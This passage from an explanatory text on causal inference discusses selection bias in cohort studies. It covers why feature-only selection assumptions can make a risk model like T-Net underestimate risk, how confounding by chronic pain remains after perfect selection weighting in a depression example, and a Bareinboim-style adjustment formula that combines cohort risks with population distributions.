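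These methods don't solve the problem with attributions. Chauhan and colleagues assume that selection depends only on the features, in which case $r(x)=1$ and the cohort already has the right risk at each combination of features. But if older people who live alone tend to stay away when they have a diagnosis, some without a diagnosis will still enrol. T-Net could therefore accept a new older patient who lives alone and give them a risk that is much too low.

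### Confounding after a perfect correction

Correcting for selection recovers the associations in the population, which may still not be causal. In the earlier depression example, perfect weights would recover the population figures of 40% for inactive and 10% for active people, but chronic pain would still account for half of that 30-point difference. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) distinguishes causal diagrams in which correcting for selection is enough from those that also require adjustment for confounding.

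Bareinboim and colleagues give a condition under which one set of variables $Z$ can deal with both problems. In the simplest case, where the feature doesn't affect any variable in $Z$, the set must block every back-door path and also account for any link between enrolment and the outcome among people with the same value of the feature. The effect then follows from

$$P(Y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(Y\mid x,z,S=1)\;P(z),$$

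where the risks come from the cohort and $P(z)$ comes from the population. Pain would be enough in the depression example if enrolment depended only on pain and activity. If depression itself also kept people away, pain would still remove the confounding but not the selection bias.
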